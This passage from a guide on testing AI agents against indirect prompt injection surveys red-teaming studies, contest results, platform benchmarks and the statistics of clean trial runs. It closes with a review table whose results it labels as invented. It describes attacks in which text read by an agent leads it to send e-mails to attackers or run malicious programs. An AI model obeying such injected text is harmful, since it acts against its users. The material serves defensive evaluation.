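An adaptive test doesn't give a defence's true failure rate either. Nasr and colleagues beat PIGuard 71% of the time, compared with 28% in the table. The two tests used different models, and the attacking program in Nasr's test also received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. Few real attackers would have that information, so 71% is a poor estimate of how often ordinary attacks would succeed. It does show that a host shouldn't rely on the classifier alone.

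A failed attack search proves little, because the search may have been weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist injection, reports that an automated attacker made no progress against most of the defended models, but does not count this as evidence of security. People can also find attacks that programs miss. On a selected set of cases, Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded 69% of the time, while human contestants collectively succeeded on every case.

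Comparing fixed and adaptive attacks fairly requires running both on the same test cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that stopped most fixed attacks had attack success rates of up to 50.0% against adaptive ones. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a "vulnerable subset" of 40, so part of the increase may come from cases that were easier to attack.

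The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. With PIGuard installed, Ma and colleagues' attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user let the text determine the action. A test of the office assistant should therefore include open-ended requests like "deal with the supplier's latest message".

Limits on what the agent can do held up better than filters. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE (which checks whether sensitive values come from the user) kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most published figures for such defences still come from fixed attacks. Filters also looked strong until researchers attacked them adaptively, so developers should test these limits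 with adaptive attacks too.

### Government tests and public contests

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI staff wrote new attacks using a random selection of office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

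Holding tasks back was a sound choice, because a real attacker seldom knows what the user will ask. CAISI wrote the new attacks for AgentDojo's office setting, but they also worked in its bank, travel and Slack settings. The model is long out of date, but the jump from 11% to 81% came entirely from better attacks.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger test, a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack normally had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's answer. 8,648 attempts succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could read the conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action to aim for, so these rates are probably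 higher than a stranger would achieve with one message.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that contestants broke every model at least once. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so contestants hadn't run out of attacks when the competition ended. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten weak models seldom worked on strong ones. A developer with a small budget should therefore start with attacks that have beaten the most resistant models.

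The contest has continued through 2026 with newer models. Its organiser, Gray Swan, has also opened a three-week public contest against complete agent products, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which is about a model from the company Reflection.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

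(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A developer who sees no successes in 300 independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%, since 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.00994.

| Trials without a success | Highest compatible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The second row is a real case. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. That is an excellent result, but it is compatible with a true success rate of one in 43 attacks. On Gray Swan's more general test, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases when they had 15 attempts.

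Even a low rate adds up over many attacks. At a 1% rate, the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, gives this chance of at least one success in 50 independent attacks:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.605 = 0.395

or about 39%. With 100 attacks, it is 63%. An assistant could pass 300 trials without a failure and still have a 39% chance of at least one breach in its next 50 attacks. To bring that chance below 5%, the rate would have to be about 0.1%, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 2,900 clean trials. The 50 exposures here are attacks that the model reads, not ordinary e-mails, so an assistant that seldom meets an attack would take much longer to reach them.

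### When trials are not independent

If a tester runs ten attacks 30 times each, the 300 trials show fairly well how the assistant handles those ten attacks. But they are closer to ten trials than 300 as evidence about new attacks, and ten trials in which no attack succeeds are still compatible with an attack success rate of 26%.

Large collections of attacks often contain many versions of the same attack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a larger collection may be one attack repeated many times, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the contest data but still found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one person, across 21 scenarios and nine models. They give a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the success rate of attacks on tool-using agents,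 but calculating an interval that narrow requires treating the attempts as independent. A different group of contestants could easily produce a rate outside it.

Repeated attempts can also succeed less often than the formula predicts, as they did against Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI tried attacks with five different goals, such as sending a harmless e-mail or running a malicious program. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, almost 100% would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so the average again hides differences between goals. For example, the average would be exactly 80% if four goals always succeeded within 25 attempts and the fifth never did. CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately, both for this reason and because some attacks do much more damage than others. Attempts to run a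 malicious program often succeeded and were serious, but an average gives them the same weight as sending the harmless e-mail.

When an attacker learns from each failure, later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones, so the formula understates the risk. Testers should count groups of similar attacks as well as individual trials, and report results separately for each kind of task.

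### Testing the model, the platform and the server

Model-only tests such as MCPTox can cover many models and cases with little effort, but they don't show whether a real host would have run the model's tool call. Other tests examine whole platforms or individual servers.

In *MCPSecBench*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 17 kinds of attack on three platforms: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and Cursor. They ran each applicable attack 15 times. The table gives the average success rate for attacks on each of four parts of the system. The client is the part of the host that turns requests into tool calls.

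| Part attacked | Claude Desktop (%) | OpenAI (%) | Cursor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 33.3 | 66.7 | 80.0 |
| Connection | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Server | 78.1 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| Host | 58.3 | 75.0 | 81.7 |

Testing only the model would have missed the attacks in the second row. These attacks intercept or redirect messages between the host and the server, so a more resistant model doesn't prevent them. They succeeded under controlled conditions in which the attacker already had a suitable position on the network. A real attacker would first have to obtain that position.

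The detailed results also show why testers must count technical failures separately. Indirect prompt injection had a 0% success rate on OpenAI's platform, but the refusal rate was also 0%. Under the benchmark's definitions, all 15 runs must have failed for technical reasons, so the result is not evidence that the platform is safe. On Claude Desktop, the same attack succeeded five times, was refused twice, and failed for technical reasons eight times. Its published success rate there is 33.3%, but it succeeded in 71% of the runs without technical failures.

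Yang, Gao and colleagues also tested two add-on protections, which stopped an average of 17.9% and 28.9% of attacks across 11 attack types. The second protection doesn't cover two of those types, which count as zero in its average. It stopped an average of about 35% of attacks across the other nine, which is still too low to rely on.

Testing a whole platform shows what could happen to a user, but not always which part is at fault. To find the cause, a tester has to change the host and the model one at a time.

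In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) focused on the server, the part that a tool's developer can fix. They built e-mail, document and cryptocurrency servers that contained common mistakes, such as a recipient field that accepts any address. A program used the record of tool calls to judge whether each attack worked. In 2,579 completed runs with four older OpenAI models, 31.9% of attacks succeeded, excluding 13 broken runs.

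They then compared these servers with hardened versions, which had lists of permitted recipients, checks on sensitive values and better logs. The changes took an average of 27 lines of code per server. A program that inspects code found 29 faults before the changes and none afterwards, but the attacks did not show the same improvement.

| Server | Attack success rate before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
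| E-mail | 33.3 | 0 |
| Cryptocurrency | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| Documents | 8.3 | 25.0 |

Half of the attacks on the cryptocurrency server still worked after it had passed the code inspection. The increase for documents may be chance, since the percentages would fit 3 and 9 successes in 36 runs each, but they give no sign that the changes helped. Hao and Tan also calculate a risk score:

residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage)

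The document server's exposure stayed at 18 while its control coverage rose from 0.125 to 0.70, so its score fell from 15.75 to 5.40. The score improved even though the measured attack success rate got worse. Hao and Tan chose the score's weights by hand and say the weights still need calibrating, so a developer should use the score to find missing controls, not to predict attacks.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
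|---|---|---|
| Model only | Which model resists a given attack best | The host's checks and faults in the connection |
| Whole platform | Whether an attack harms the user of a finished product | Which part caused the failure |
| Server side | Whether a change to one server reduces harm | How the server behaves with other hosts and models |

A developer with time for only one of these should test the whole platform, because that is what the user will run. The other two become useful for finding the cause once an attack succeeds.

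### A completed review

The table below applies the procedure to the office assistant. **All the results are invented.** The developer should decide what failure rate is acceptable before running each test, or they may be tempted to accept whatever rate they get. In the fourth row, the 300 attacks differ in approach as well as wording, so the 1% limit is a reasonable estimate for attacks of that general kind.

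| Assumption | Test | Invented result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calculator's description doesn't affect e-mail | Add 100 different false rules about recipients and request an e-mail each time | 3 of 100 e-mails went to the wrong address, and none in the normal cases | Replace the supplier's description and test again |
| The assistant looks for the user's meetings in the mailbox | Make 200 requests with known answers | 4 of 200 searched the web instead | Accept, but show the source of each answer |
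| The exchange rate from web search is current | Substitute last year's rate in 100 conversions | 58 of 100 totals were wrong, with 2 warnings | Check the rate with a central bank before any total goes out |
| Text in an e-mail can't make the assistant write to an unknown address | Have someone who knows the safeguards try 300 attacks | The model attempted 6 such e-mails, and the host blocked all 6 | Keep the block, and require approval for bank details because the rate could still be near 1% |
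| An approved description stays the same | Change 20 descriptions after approval | The host caught all 20 | Accept |
| The e-mail supplier's remote code stays the same | Change the code on a test server 5 times, leaving the description alone | The host caught none | Use the company's own mail provider |
| Users notice a wrong address in an approval request | Mix 50 wrong addresses with 450 correct ones | Users approved 14 of the 50 | Show where each address came from, and don't rely on approval alone |
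| The safeguards leave ordinary work intact | Run 200 normal tasks with the safeguards off and on | The assistant completed 184 with them off and 170 with them on, mostly because of new recipients | Let users add a recipient before the task starts, then test again |
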